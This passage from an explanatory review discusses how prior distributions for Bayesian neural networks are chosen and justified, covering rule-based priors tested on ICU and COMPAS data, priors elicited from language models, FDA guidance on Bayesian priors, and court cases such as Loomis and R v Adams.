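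In practice, software evaluates the divergence at a limited number of inputs, where it can be finite. The result then depends on how many inputs the analyst chose, and it does not converge to a true value as that number grows. The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem because it measures how far draws must be moved, and a draw near a line needs to move only a short distance to reach it. Tran and colleagues chose it for a different reason, which is that the KL divergence contains a term that is hard to estimate from samples. When they tried to tune weight priors with the KL divergence, the match improved for a few steps and then got worse. Their method also predicted better than that of Sun and colleagues on most of the regression datasets.

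### Priors learned from related tasks

A hospital may have no expert with an opinion on kernels but plenty of data from other hospitals. Suppose that at twenty hospitals, the log-odds of death after a certain operation average −2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A twenty-first hospital could use N(−2, 0.5²) as its prior, which puts its risk between 5% and 27% with 95% probability. Meta-learning extends this idea to whole networks by adjusting the prior so that, after a few examples from each earlier task, the network predicts the rest of that task well.

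Tran and colleagues distinguish this approach from their own because they want to fix the prior before seeing any outcomes. Nalisnick and colleagues use their prior for a related purpose, so that a network can learn how much information to share between tasks with few examples each. In reinforcement learning, van der Vaart and colleagues found that a prior learned from other tasks performed better than both the Gaussian and the Laplace prior.

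Such a prior makes it unusually clear whose belief the probability expresses. It describes how much the earlier tasks differed from one another, and anyone can ask which tasks they were. The relative could be told that the 16% starts from the records of twenty named hospitals. This answer depends on the assumption that the new hospital resembles the others, and twenty hospitals are little evidence of how unusual a hospital can be.

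### Is a kernel easier for an expert to judge?

For risk against age, the prior can clearly be placed on functions, because a doctor can look at sample curves and reject the ones that no illness follows. Interpreting the prior becomes difficult again as the number of inputs grows. The usual extension of the kernel gives each input its own lengthscale, so the hospital's ten inputs require ten lengthscales and an amplitude. Eleven questions are manageable, and each concerns a patient's measurements.

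But the kernel multiplies the correlations for the separate inputs, so the answers combine in a way few people would foresee. Suppose two patients differ by half a lengthscale on every input. With one input, the correlation between their log-odds is 0.88. With ten inputs, it is 0.29. With 300 inputs, it is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the network can learn practically nothing about one patient from the other's records. A doctor could therefore give 300 reasonable answers that together imply the unreasonable belief that no patient resembles any other.

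Tran and colleagues avoid this by choosing lengthscales with a general rule. For regression, the typical lengthscale is √(2d), where d is the number of inputs. With standardised inputs, this is about the distance between two randomly chosen cases, so the correlation between such cases is around 0.37 regardless of the number of inputs. The rule is a sensible default, but like the standard Gaussian prior, it comes from a formula and uses no information about the illness.

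Even a single lengthscale is hard to interpret for images. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and Tran and colleagues used a typical lengthscale of 512, more than six times what their regression rule would give. The average squared distance between two standardised photographs is about 6,144, so the correlation under their form of the kernel is exp(−6,144/512²), or 0.98. Before training, this GP treats a cat and a lorry as almost the same input. With their typical variance of 8, each of the ten class scores has a standard deviation of 2.8 across draws, but the difference in a score between two photographs within one draw has a standard deviation of only 0.6. Most draws would therefore favour the same few classes for nearly every photograph, which is what Wenzel and colleagues objected to in the N(0, 1) weight prior. Tuning the weight prior to this GP still improved accuracy,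 so the GP evidently works as a regulariser. But a radiologist shown the same kernel for X-ray images would have no more reason to endorse it than to endorse a weight variance.

Tran and colleagues concede that their choice of GP priors is "essentially heuristic" and that no theory makes them superior. In their experiments, and in those on the ridgelet prior, the Mercer prior and learned activations, the researchers chose the kernels themselves or used standard ones. Matsubara and colleagues assume that a domain expert can supply a suitable GP, which is plausible for a curve of one or two variables. For an image, or a record with hundreds of fields, the expert would have to judge simulated predictions for particular patients. This is the predictive elicitation described earlier, and it leaves the same gaps between the patients the expert was asked about.

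## Can expert knowledge of a medical or legal task be written into the prior?

A doctor who could not choose a lengthscale can often state a rule, such as one for deciding which intensive care patients need treatment. Yang, Lorch and colleagues (2020) build such rules into a weight prior in *Incorporating Interpretable Output Constraints in Bayesian Neural Networks*. They tested the method on hospital records and on risk labels for criminal defendants, two of the sensitive uses that Matsubara and colleagues had in mind.

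### Turning a rule into a prior

A rule names a region of inputs and the outputs that it allows or forbids there. The prior is

p(w) ∝ p₀(w) × ∏ₜ g(f(xₜ; w))

Here p₀ is a base prior, for which Yang and colleagues use the standard Gaussian. The points x₁, …, x_T are imaginary patients that the software draws from the region where the rule applies, f(xₜ; w) is the network's output for one of them, and g is a density that is high for outputs that obey the rule. Weight settings that break the rule lose nearly all their probability. The doctor doesn't have to think about weights. The usual methods of approximate inference still work because the result is a density on weights.

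In the hospital test, g is proportional to q³⁹(1 − q), where q is the network's probability of treatment, so g is about seven billion times larger at q = 95% than at q = 50%. The expression q³⁹(1 − q) is also exactly the likelihood of 40 patient records, 39 of them with treatment. The rule therefore has the same effect as adding 40 invented records for each imaginary patient, and a doctor can at least discuss those records. But if an engineer draws 100 imaginary patients instead of 50, the number of invented records doubles, although the doctor has given no new information.

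The prior makes violations rare but doesn't rule them out. To enforce a rule strictly, the software can discard sampled networks that break it. In a toy problem with one input, this eliminated every sample from an ordinary BNN, but only 4% of the samples from a BNN whose prior used five imaginary inputs.

### Treatment in intensive care

The hospital test used 405,000 hourly records from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients in Boston. The network uses eight measurements to predict whether staff gave fluids or vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) in that hour. Two rules call for treatment, one if creatinine and urea nitrogen are high and urine output is low, and the other if lactate is high and bicarbonate is low.

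| | Standard Gaussian prior | Prior with both rules |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, training data | 0.713 | 0.735 |
| F1 score, training data | 0.548 | 0.565 |
| Accuracy, test data | 0.738 | 0.706 |
| F1 score, test data | 0.222 | 0.290 |
| Share of rule-region points that break a rule | 0.783 | 0.136 |

The F1 score combines the share of predicted treatments that happened with the share of actual treatments that the network predicted. With the rules, the F1 score rose but test accuracy fell by three points, although Yang and colleagues say that the rules preserved accuracy. These figures imply that, over 69,000 test hours, the network correctly predicted about 4,100 treatments with the rules and 2,600 without them, while its total errors rose from about 18,100 to 20,300. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a treatment than to predict a needless one.

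The drop in violations is limited evidence that the rules would help in practice. The researchers had removed every record in the rules' region from the training data, so the ordinary network had no examples of such patients to learn from. The test shows that a rule can fill a gap in the records, but not that a hospital with complete records would benefit. The violation figures also come from 5,000 sampled points without outcomes, so they measure how often predictions follow the rules, not whether the predictions are correct.

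A doctor might object that neither rule mentions blood pressure, although the treatment is for low blood pressure. The doctor could spot this omission in seconds, but nobody could find a medical mistake by looking at a weight variance.

### Risk labels for defendants

COMPAS is a proprietary system that scores defendants in the United States on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against African American defendants. Yang and colleagues used ProPublica's data on 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Their network predicts whether COMPAS labelled a defendant high-risk, not whether the defendant reoffended.

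They wanted the predicted probability not to depend on race. The rule they wrote sets it equal to the defendant's record over the following two years, 1 for someone who reoffended and 0 for someone who did not. They ran the test with and without race among the inputs:

| | Race included, Gaussian prior | Race included, with rule | Race excluded, Gaussian prior | Race excluded, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
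| Accuracy | 0.837 | 0.708 | 0.835 | 0.734 |
| F1 score | 0.611 | 0.424 | 0.590 | 0.274 |
| African American defendants labelled high-risk | 35.5% | 33.5% | 30.9% | 20.3% |
| Other defendants labelled high-risk | 10.8% | 30.6% | 12.3% | 15.6% |

The same rule affected defendants quite differently depending on whether race was included. With race included, the gap between African American and other defendants shrank from 24.7 points to 2.9, almost entirely because the network labelled nearly three times as many other defendants high-risk. With race excluded, the gap shrank from 18.6 points to 4.7, mostly because fewer African American defendants got that label.

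Accuracy here means agreement with COMPAS. The researchers consider the COMPAS labels biased, so they expected accuracy to fall. They measured it on the training data because the dataset was small. Neither accuracy figure shows whether the network would predict reoffending better than COMPAS.

The rule isn't race-neutral either. If 50% of one group and 40% of another had a record of reoffending, a network that followed the rule perfectly would label 50% of the first group and 40% of the second high-risk. Any racial bias in whom the police arrest would carry over into the predictions. The two-year record is also one of the network's nine inputs, so the network could satisfy the rule by copying that record. No court has that information when it decides about a defendant. The experiment shows that a prior can change a network's labels, but the network could not serve as a risk score.

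For this test, Yang and colleagues used a variant of their method that first finds a normal distribution for each weight so that the network follows the rule. They then divided the variances by 30 to 40 before training on the labels. In MacKay's ratio λ/(λ + α), dividing the prior variance by 30 multiplies α by 30. A direction in weight space with λ = 45 and α = 5 would go from being 90% determined by the data to 23%. The rule's influence relative to the labels therefore depended partly on a number the researchers picked, which did not represent any belief about defendants.

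### A demand is not a belief

Yang and colleagues distinguish rules that add information where data are sparse from rules that correct biased data, and consider both fully consistent with Bayesian inference. The arithmetic is the same for both, but a rule that people ought to be treated alike changes what the posterior means.

Suppose an analyst believes that the risk of rearrest is either 40% in each of two groups of defendants, or 50% in the first and 30% in the second. Before seeing any data, the analyst thinks both possibilities are equally likely. In the data, 50 of 100 people in the first group and 30 of 100 in the second were rearrested. This favours unequal risks by about 67 to 1, so the predicted risks are about 50% and 30%.

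Now suppose the analyst has the same beliefs but also thinks the tool should treat the groups alike, and writes this into the prior as odds of 99 to 1 in favour of equal risks. The predicted risks become 44% and 36%. Nobody believes these numbers, including the analyst, and they don't treat the groups alike either. After another 100 people per group with the same results, the predictions are 49.8% and 30.2%, so the demand for equality has almost no effect. Evidence like this should override a belief that the rates are equal, but not a demand for equal treatment, which doesn't depend on the rates being equal.

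Part of the reported epistemic uncertainty would also measure how strongly the analyst wanted equality, and a reader would mistake it for missing knowledge. Decision theory avoids this by separating probabilities from values. The analyst reports 50% and 30%, and the court or legislature openly decides what to do about the difference.

The best defence of the COMPAS rule is that the labels are faulty measurements because COMPAS overstates the risk of African American defendants. This belief about the world could be right, but it belongs in the likelihood, which describes how the labels came about. Aitchison's correction similarly describes how people selected images. With the belief in the likelihood, the analyst could test it against the data.

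A credit-scoring test in the same paper has a similar problem. Its rule is to predict no financial distress for borrowers under 35, even if they use much of their available credit, although Yang and colleagues state that high use is associated with distress. The rule is wrong as a forecast, but a lender might defend it as a policy. Yang and colleagues concede that an expert could state a mistaken or even malicious rule, and recommend publishing the rules so that others can review them.

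### Learning a prior from a penalty

Sam, Pukdee and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Neural Networks with Domain Knowledge Priors*, accept any rule that someone can write as a penalty φ, which is zero when the network complies and positive when it does not. Their prior is

p(w | φ) ∝ p₀(w) × ∏ᵢ exp(−φ(w, xᵢ)² / 2τ²)

where p₀ is again the standard Gaussian, the xᵢ are cases without known outcomes, and τ sets the tolerance. A penalty of τ on one case multiplies the density by 0.61, and a penalty of 3τ multiplies it by 0.011. The software approximates this density with a normal distribution in which weights can vary together, then uses that as the prior for ordinary training. A penalty can express things that are awkward to put into a GP kernel, for instance that a classifier should ignore an image's background.

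On digit images with a misleading patch in the background, such a penalty raised accuracy from 76.4% to 78.2%. For a double pendulum with friction, the rule was that energy cannot increase. The penalty made predictions break this rule far less, but their average error rose from 0.0036 to 0.0041. The researchers attribute this to the 18,000 labelled examples, which had already taught the network enough. On employment records from Alabama, the penalty was the squared difference between the predicted employment rates of Black and white people. Networks sampled with this penalty had smaller differences without losing accuracy, though the penalty again expresses a requirement rather than a belief.

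For intensive care, Sam and colleagues reused the two rules on treatment with a newer version of the Boston database and 2,000 labelled hours. The new prior raised the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the network ranks a treated hour above an untreated one, from 0.6981 to 0.6983, which is no improvement in practice. Before training, networks drawn from the new prior followed the rules almost perfectly, with an average penalty of 0.0006 against 0.29 for the standard Gaussian. After training, the penalty was 0.1619 with the new prior and 0.1624 with the Gaussian.

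The rule was in the prior but had almost no effect on the predictions. The researchers' explanation is that the network had already learned much of the rule from the labels. But the remaining penalty suggests that staff often did not follow the rule, or that the prior had very little influence on training. The rule's thresholds may have contributed. They were 2.2 mmol/L for lactate, the top of the normal range, and 22 mmol/L for bicarbonate, the bottom of its normal range. A lactate reading of 2.3 and a bicarbonate reading of 21 would trigger the rule, though few doctors would prescribe a vasopressor on those alone.

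Sam and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which often did as well or better. They added the penalty directly to the training error of ordinary networks and averaged several networks. This ensemble reached 81.8% on the digits, and its error on the pendulum was 0.0003, less than a tenth of the BNN's. In intensive care it made no difference. The advantage of a prior is that the software has to evaluate the penalty only while learning the prior, not for every network in the ensemble. The researchers also transferred their priors to wider networks by matching the functions they produce, without using the rule again. A hospital could therefore share a prior based on a rule it derived from private records.

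A method can also estimate from the data how strictly some rules hold. *Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference* (2026) does this for rules such as "predicted emergency and planned admissions must add up to the predicted total". Its method reduced violations without reducing accuracy. It covers only linear equalities, so it could not express the treatment rules.

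### How much the inputs can explain

Experts may know roughly how hard a task is even when they have no rule for individual cases. Geneticists, for example, often know that few variants of a gene affect a trait and that together these explain perhaps 1% of its variation. Cui, Havulinna and colleagues (2021) turn both statements into a prior in *Informative Bayesian Neural Network Priors for Weak Signals*.

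The usual "spike-and-slab" prior includes each input independently with probability p. With 400 inputs and p = 0.05, it implies about 20 relevant inputs, with a standard deviation of about four, so it cannot represent an expert's belief that any number up to 30 is plausible. Cui and colleagues let the expert choose a distribution for the number of relevant inputs, m, and then treat all sets of m inputs as equally likely. Inputs then compete for inclusion, so finding the relevant ones helps to exclude the others. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* also makes weights compete, by dividing a shared variance among those that enter a unit, but it does not use an expert's view of how many inputs matter.

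The share of variance explained is

PVE = Var(f) / (Var(f) + σ²)

where Var(f) is the variance of the network's predictions across patients and σ² is the variance of the noise. Suppose the hospital's network predicts a numerical outcome with noise variance 1. If all its weights have a standard deviation of 1, Var(f) is about 175, so the prior assumes that the inputs explain over 99% of the variation. To assume 1%, the analyst would have to reduce the standard deviation of the weights to about 0.09. Cui and colleagues have a computer find such scales, so the geneticist only has to state the percentage.

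Researchers tested this on data from 4,620 Finns, using variants in six genes to predict substances in the blood. Knowing the explained variance improved accuracy for every gene. Without it, a Gaussian prior with a cross-validated scale could do worse than predicting the average for everyone. On seven standard regression datasets, both kinds of knowledge together made little difference until the researchers added 100 irrelevant inputs and a lot of noise. The fully informed prior then had the lowest error on four of the seven, but the gains were modest, such as a drop from 0.850 to 0.827 on the bicycle-rental data.

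For forecasts of traffic to Wikipedia pages, even a uniform prior on the explained variance cut the error at 28 days from 0.664 to 0.622, because the default prior implied that the network could explain almost all the variance. The uniform prior made no difference at seven days. The explained variance as defined here applies only to numerical outcomes, so a network that predicts death or survival would need a different measure.

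### Asking a language model

If experts have no time for elicitation, a language model might be used instead. *AutoElicit* asks a language model for the mean and standard deviation of each coefficient in a linear model, repeats the question in 100 wordings, and mixes the answers into a prior. In a linear model, the belief that more previous infections raise the risk becomes a positive mean for the coefficient on previous infections.

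The paper's strongest result concerns urinary infections in people with dementia. The private dataset has 371 labelled days from 78 people, described by ten measurements from sensors in their homes. The elicited priors beat a standard normal prior at every size of training set and reached the same peak accuracy about 220 days earlier in the study. The paper also tested four public clinical datasets. On the heart disease dataset, GPT-3.5-turbo mostly returned standard normal distributions and gave no benefit, but priors from two stronger models helped.

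Such priors remain unreliable with more recent models. Zou and Liu (2026) audited two, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* On 18 further regression problems, the elicited means helped on six and hurt on four. Errors correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated questions, wordings and the two models, so averaging 20 answers was no better than using one. Much of the shared error came from the models estimating each input's effect on its own instead of its effect with the other inputs held fixed.

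The language models' uncertainty estimates were also unreliable. Their ranges contained the true coefficients between 10% and 100% of the time, depending on the problem. Zou and Liu therefore recommend taking only the means from the language model and using the data to set how much weight those means get.

None of this work puts an elicited prior on a neural network. *AutoElicit* leaves networks to future work and suggests asking a language model how to augment the training data. Three related papers from 2025 also elicit priors only for parameters that a person can describe. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* elicits priors for the coefficients of a heart-disease model, *LLM-BI* translates plain sentences about an intercept and a slope into priors, and *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?* elicits priors for clinical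 parameters one at a time. *Large Language Bayes* (2025) has the language model write an entire statistical model, which avoids the need to interpret a network's weights.

In one of the audit's controls, Zou and Liu replaced the input names with "feature_1", "feature_2" and so on, and Claude returned a standard normal prior every time. When they forbade that answer, its replies followed a fixed pattern based on the order of the inputs. A hidden weight such as u₇₁ also has no name that means anything outside the network, so a language model asked for its prior would probably return the standard normal that engineers already use by default.

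### The rest of the prior

Two treatment rules cover a small part of the cases an intensive-care network has to handle. If each of the eight measurements is low, normal or high, there are 6,561 kinds of patient. The rules apply to 945 of them, or 14%, and the doctor has given no guidance on the rest. In the toy experiments by Yang and colleagues, uncertainty matched that of an ordinary BNN except near the rule's region. They present this as a strength because the rule does not make the network overconfident outside that region, but it also means that the default prior still applies there.

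In other architectures, a rule can also change predictions for patients the doctor never considered. In the simplest ReLU network from earlier, with one input and no biases, the log-odds always lie on a straight line through zero. A rule that the risk at age 80 must be at least 95% therefore forces the risk at age 40 to be at least 81%. Yang and colleagues used bell-shaped units, which respond more locally than the ReLU units of Sam and colleagues, but still warn that rules can interact with a small network in ways an expert cannot see.

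The hidden layers also keep a default prior. Cui and colleagues apply their knowledge of relevant inputs only to the first layer, because people rarely know anything about the hidden layers. Their prior on the explained variance adjusts the scale of the other layers, but it does not encode whether risk should rise smoothly with age or jump at a threshold.

A doctor who approves the rules has therefore not approved every patient's risk estimate. The hospital could compute each estimate with and without the rules and show both. If the two are the same, the rules had no effect, and the doctor's approval gives the patient no additional reason to trust the estimate.

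## What do medicine and the courts require of an uncertainty estimate?

Doctors and judges use risk estimates to make decisions, so a change in an estimate matters most near the point where the decision changes. Suppose doctors consider missing a patient who goes on to die four times as bad as moving a patient to intensive monitoring needlessly. If the risk of death is p, the expected harm of doing nothing is 4p and the expected harm of moving the patient is 1 − p, so they should move anyone whose risk is above 20%. In the toy example, the neutral analyst and the pessimist had the same eight records but put the risk at 16% and 25% respectively, so only the pessimist would move the patient.

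Patients also use uncertainty estimates to make decisions. Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare*, describe two groups of melanoma patients with the same average survival time but a much wider spread in one group. A patient who is almost certain to have little time left may change plans that a patient with uncertain prospects would keep. Patients given only the average could not tell which situation they were in.

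### Equal scores, different patients

*Analyzing The Role Of Model Uncertainty For Electronic Health Records* (Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues, 2020) measured how much such estimates can vary when nothing about the patient changes. The researchers used MIMIC-III, the Boston database, with records of 46,520 patients, 9,974 of whom died during their stay. They tuned a recurrent neural network, which reads records in time order, to predict these deaths. Then they trained 200 copies that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training.

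The 200 copies performed almost identically on the usual measures, but for some patients their predicted risks were spread over as much as 57.5 percentage points. The area under the ROC curve averaged 0.862 on test patients, with a standard deviation of 0.003 across copies. Predicted risks differed from observed death rates by an average of 1.6 percentage points. A hospital comparing these scores would have had no reason to prefer one copy to another.

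A range of this kind depends on the two most extreme copies, so it overstates the typical disagreement. The researchers therefore also compared decisions, giving each copy its own risk threshold, chosen to catch 70% of the deaths with as few false alarms as possible. The copies' predictions of whether the patient would die agreed for one of the two patients shown but were deeply divided for the other, whose prediction would depend on which copy the hospital installed.

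Networks with equally good overall scores can still give the same patient different risks. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are old, half have high lactate, and the two traits are independent. The death rate is 45% for patients with both traits, 25% for patients with only one, and 5% for the rest. A network that uses only age predicts 35% for old patients and 15% for young ones. A network that uses only lactate predicts 35% for high lactate and 15% for low. Each network's predictions match the average death rates in the two groups it distinguishes, and the networks' overall scores are identical. Yet an old patient with low lactate gets 35% from the first network and 15% from the second, while the true rate for such patients is 25%.

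The choice of seed also affected groups of patients differently. Among the 200 copies, those that did better for men tended to do worse for women (correlation −0.44). Uncertainty rose with age, as did the death rate. Dusenberry and colleagues warn that chance variation in training could harm some groups without affecting the overall score.

These 200 were ordinary networks with no explicit prior. The researchers also trained five Bayesian versions by variational inference. They differed in which layers had distributions over their weights. Every weight prior was a normal distribution with mean zero. An automated search chose the learning rate, the network size and the prior's standard deviation, which could range from 0.135 to 1. The chosen standard deviations were between 0.149 and 0.292. For the output layer's weights, the search chose 0.149 in two versions, 0.162 in another and 0.252 in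 a fourth. The priors were regularisers, tuned like any other setting, so these differences did not reflect different beliefs about the weights.

The priors still produced useful networks. The best version on the Boston data put distributions only on the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word, drug or test. This version had an area under the curve of 0.861, against 0.864 for the averaged ensemble of 200 ordinary networks, and it had 7.2 million weights to the ensemble's 1.2 billion. For the four patients whose results the researchers plotted, the two methods spread their predictions in much the same way. The Bayesian network was also more uncertain about words that rarely appear in doctors' notes than about common ones, as one would expect. But the researchers tuned the prior for overall performance and did not report how much one patient's range of predicted risks changes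 with the prior, which a doctor would want to know before using that range to decide whether to order another test.

### What the FDA asks of a prior

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and medical devices, has accepted some Bayesian analyses for years. It has published guidance on using Bayesian methods in trials of devices (*Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Statistics in Medical Device Clinical Trials*, 2010) and draft guidance for trials of drugs and biological products (*Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, 2026). Bayesian methods had a limited role in pivotal drug trials before the 2026 draft, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*. Both FDA documents are non-binding and concern clinical trials, so neither applies directly to a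 hospital's diagnostic network, but they show what a medical regulator wants to know about a prior.

In a trial, the unknown quantity is usually the size of a treatment's effect, d. The company and the FDA agree beforehand on a success criterion such as

Pr(d > a) > c

where a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit and c is the probability required. The prior often comes from earlier trials. Rebyota, a treatment made from donated gut bacteria that prevents repeated *C. difficile* infections, reached the market in 2022 after an analysis that combined its final trial with an earlier one.

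Under the draft, a reader may take the final probability at face value if the prior accurately summarises what people knew before the trial. A 98% probability that the drug works then means a 2% probability that it doesn't, and the FDA can ask whether 2% is small enough. If the prior expresses only general uncertainty, the company can instead calibrate the criterion by simulating many trials of a useless drug and setting c so that at most 2.5% of them succeed. In simple trials with a flat prior, c is 0.975. The FDA then relies on the error rate of the whole procedure, so nobody needs to interpret 0.975 as a degree of belief.

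This is close to the argument of Matsubara and colleagues, except that the FDA accepts a controlled error rate when the prior does not summarise anyone's knowledge.

In either case, the company should justify the assumptions behind the prior and, if it borrows earlier data, explain why those data are relevant and how it avoided picking only favourable studies. It should document the prior in full before the trial, including any prior that it implies for another quantity of interest, and describe how the computation works. It should also repeat the analysis under a range of other reasonable priors. These are recommendations, but a company that ignores them risks a long dispute with its reviewers.

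The FDA also wants to know how much the prior contributes, expressed as a number of patients. For simple models this is easy. As *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) explains, the two parameters of a Beta prior, a standard choice for an unknown rate, act like counts of earlier patients with and without the outcome. The doctor whose experience was worth 17 patients, of whom 3 died, holds a Beta(3, 14) prior. For other models, the device guidance gives a formula for the effective sample size,

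ESS = n × V₁ / V₂

The effective sample size is nV₁/V₂, where n is the number of patients in the trial, V₁ is the variance of the estimate under a non-informative prior, and V₂ is its variance under the proposed prior. If the proposed prior cuts the variance by a third in a trial of 100 patients, the effective sample size is 150, so the prior adds as much information as 50 more patients. A prior that adds more information than the trial's own patients may be too strong.

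### Would the standard Gaussian prior pass?

Suppose a developer had to answer the same questions about the hospital's diagnostic network.

| What the FDA asks for | Can the developer supply it for a standard Gaussian weight prior? |
|---|---|
| Full specification in advance | Yes: one variance, the architecture and the scaling of the inputs |
| Reasons why the assumptions are plausible | No medical reasons, only evidence of good predictions |
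| Information behind the prior | None, unless earlier data set the variance |
| Implied prior on the quantity of interest | Yes, by simulation, for each kind of patient |
| Influence as a number of patients | Yes, but the number can mislead |
| Results under other reasonable priors | Yes, if there is enough computing power to retrain |
| Evidence that the computation is reliable | Difficult for large networks |

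The number of patients a prior is equivalent to misleads because it measures how strongly the prior resists new data, not whether the prior is sensible. On the log-odds scale, an N(0, 1) prior is as spread out as a Beta prior equivalent to about five patients, and an N(0, 10²) prior is as spread out as one equivalent to 0.3 of a patient. Under the second prior, a single case moved the risk to 92%, although its low patient count makes it look almost harmless. By the same measure, the hospital's untrained network, with a standard deviation of 1 for every weight, is equivalent to about a sixth of a patient.

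The developer could defend the prior by calling it non-informative, since a prior that adds no outside information needs less justification. The drug industry group PhRMA made this general point in its comments on the draft, according to RAPS, a news service for regulatory professionals. PhRMA fears that the FDA's demands could discourage companies from using non-informative priors. The complaint is fair for a prior on a single treatment effect, which the trial data will usually outweigh.

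It is weaker for a network. The draft warns that when the data provide little information about a parameter, a non-informative prior may favour values that everyone knows to be unlikely and may strongly affect the result. The data provide little information about many directions in a network's weight space, including the weight on a laboratory test that the training hospital never recorded. The draft also warns that a prior that is vague about one quantity can imply an unintended assumption about another, and asks companies to look into this. The N(0, 1) weight prior does this by implying strong assumptions about patients.

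To test other reasonable priors, the developer needs a way to decide which are reasonable. In a trial, the obvious alternatives give earlier studies more weight or less. For a network, a doctor could use a prior predictive check to reject the standard deviations that imply absurd risks. The developer can then retrain the network under each remaining prior and report how each patient's risk changes. If a patient's risk ranges from 16% to 25% and the threshold is 20%, the doctor learns that the decision depends on the prior as well as the records.

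The evidence on computation may be the hardest to provide. Under the draft, a developer should provide evidence that the sampling method has converged, and the sampler in the study of nine regression datasets had not. A developer who cooled the posterior would also have to justify giving current patients extra weight. At a temperature of 0.1, for example, 200 patients would count as 2,000. The "power priors" described in the draft instead reduce the weight of earlier patients, by raising the contribution of their data to a power between 0 and 1, so that each counts for less than a new patient.

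The regulator would not necessarily accept a prior just because a doctor understands it, either. The device guidance calls priors based on expert opinion "problematic", because approval could stall if the FDA's advisers disagree with the experts. Priors based directly on data from other studies are the easiest to evaluate. The 2026 draft is a little more open. It allows formal elicitation from experts to help decide how much to borrow, if the company consults the agency first. The FDA mainly wants priors based on evidence that other people can check, so it would prefer the prior learned from twenty other hospitals to a cardiologist's judgement about a kernel.

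Even that prior would have to meet the device guidance's requirement that clinicians be unable to predict whether the new study's result will be higher or lower than the earlier ones, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. If doctors know that the twenty-first hospital admits sicker patients, they can predict the direction, and the developer has to adjust for the difference. This is a question about patients, which doctors can debate. When the FDA reviewed diabetes drugs for children in 2023, its reviewers similarly had to decide whether results from adults were relevant, and they concluded that the disease was similar enough in both groups.

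### What a defendant can contest

A patient and a doctor generally want the same thing from a risk estimate, but in court someone usually has a reason to challenge it, so it matters whether they can. Suppose a tool openly assumes that 30% of released defendants are rearrested within two years, and gives that assumption as much weight as the records of 20 people. Its data include ten people with this defendant's history, two of whom were rearrested. The estimated risk is (6 + 2) / 30, or 27%. If the defence shows that the local rate is really 20%, the estimate becomes (4 + 2) / 30, or 20%.

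If the tool is a BNN and its stated assumption is a standard deviation of 0.149 for each weight, the defendant has no direct way to dispute it, because no crime statistics bear on it. A defendant could still challenge the assumption through its effects by having an expert retrain the network with a standard deviation of 0.25 and show whether the defendant's estimated risk changes. That would require a computer and the developer's cooperation in sharing the software and training data, as well as the expert.

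The best-known American case on risk scores involved less disclosure than that. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), decided by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. A report prepared for sentencing showed his COMPAS scores as three bars on a scale from one to ten, all indicating a high risk. The trial judge mentioned the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history when ruling out probation, and imposed consecutive sentences of four and seven years, with six of the eleven years in confinement.

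Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret and did not disclose how it weighed the factors. Loomis argued that this violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information, because he could not check the calculation. His expert testified that the court did not even know whether COMPAS compared him with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the argument. Loomis could not examine the calculation, but he could check the 21 questions and answers about his criminal record, such as the entry for 12 earlier arrests, and argue that other information showed the scores were wrong. The court allowed judges to consider the scores within limits, which the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) reproduces. A judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone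 or for how long, may not treat them as the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely in the community, and must give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the scores.

The court also required a written warning with any report that contains the scores. On accuracy, it must say that:

- the developer has kept the method secret;
- nobody has yet validated the tool for Wisconsin's population;
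- some studies have asked whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- users must keep monitoring and readjusting such tools as populations change.

The last warning is about covariate shift, which can make a BNN fail. None of the warnings requires a margin of error around the defendant's own score. Wisconsin judges therefore learn general reasons to doubt COMPAS, but not whether its score is less reliable for Loomis than for another defendant. A BNN with a published prior would satisfy this ruling more easily than COMPAS did because it would disclose more, but the court asked so little of the method that satisfying the ruling would not count for much in the prior's favor.

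The ruling concerned sentencing, where Wisconsin's rules of evidence do not apply, so the court did not consider whether COMPAS would meet the Daubert standard. US federal courts and many state courts apply this standard to scientific evidence at trial. Under it, judges consider whether anyone has tested the method and how often it is wrong.

### Bayes' theorem before a jury

In *R v Adams* (1996), an English court considered a prior that everyone in the room could understand. The prosecution of Denis Adams for rape rested on a DNA match. Its expert put the chance that an unrelated man would match at 1 in 200 million, and the defence argued that it could be as high as 1 in 2 million. The other evidence favoured Adams. The victim had not picked him out at an identity parade, and his girlfriend gave him an alibi. A statistician for the defence explained to the jurors how to put a number on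 each piece of evidence and combine the numbers with Bayes' theorem.

Suppose a juror puts the odds of guilt at 1 to 4 million before considering the DNA. A match probability of 1 in 200 million raises the odds to 50 to 1 in favour of guilt, or 98%. A match probability of 1 in 2 million raises them only to 1 to 2, or 33%. A second juror who starts at 1 to 40 million would reach 83% in the first case and 5% in the second. The verdict can therefore depend on the starting odds, or prior, and each juror could explain their prior in ordinary terms, such as the number of men in the area who could have committed the crime.

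The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction and ordered a retrial because the judge had not properly told the jurors how to weigh the evidence if they chose not to use the theorem. It also strongly criticised the method, holding that jurors should judge evidence by common sense and their knowledge of the world, and warning that figures can look objective even though they depend on judgement. The second jury also convicted Adams, and his second appeal failed.

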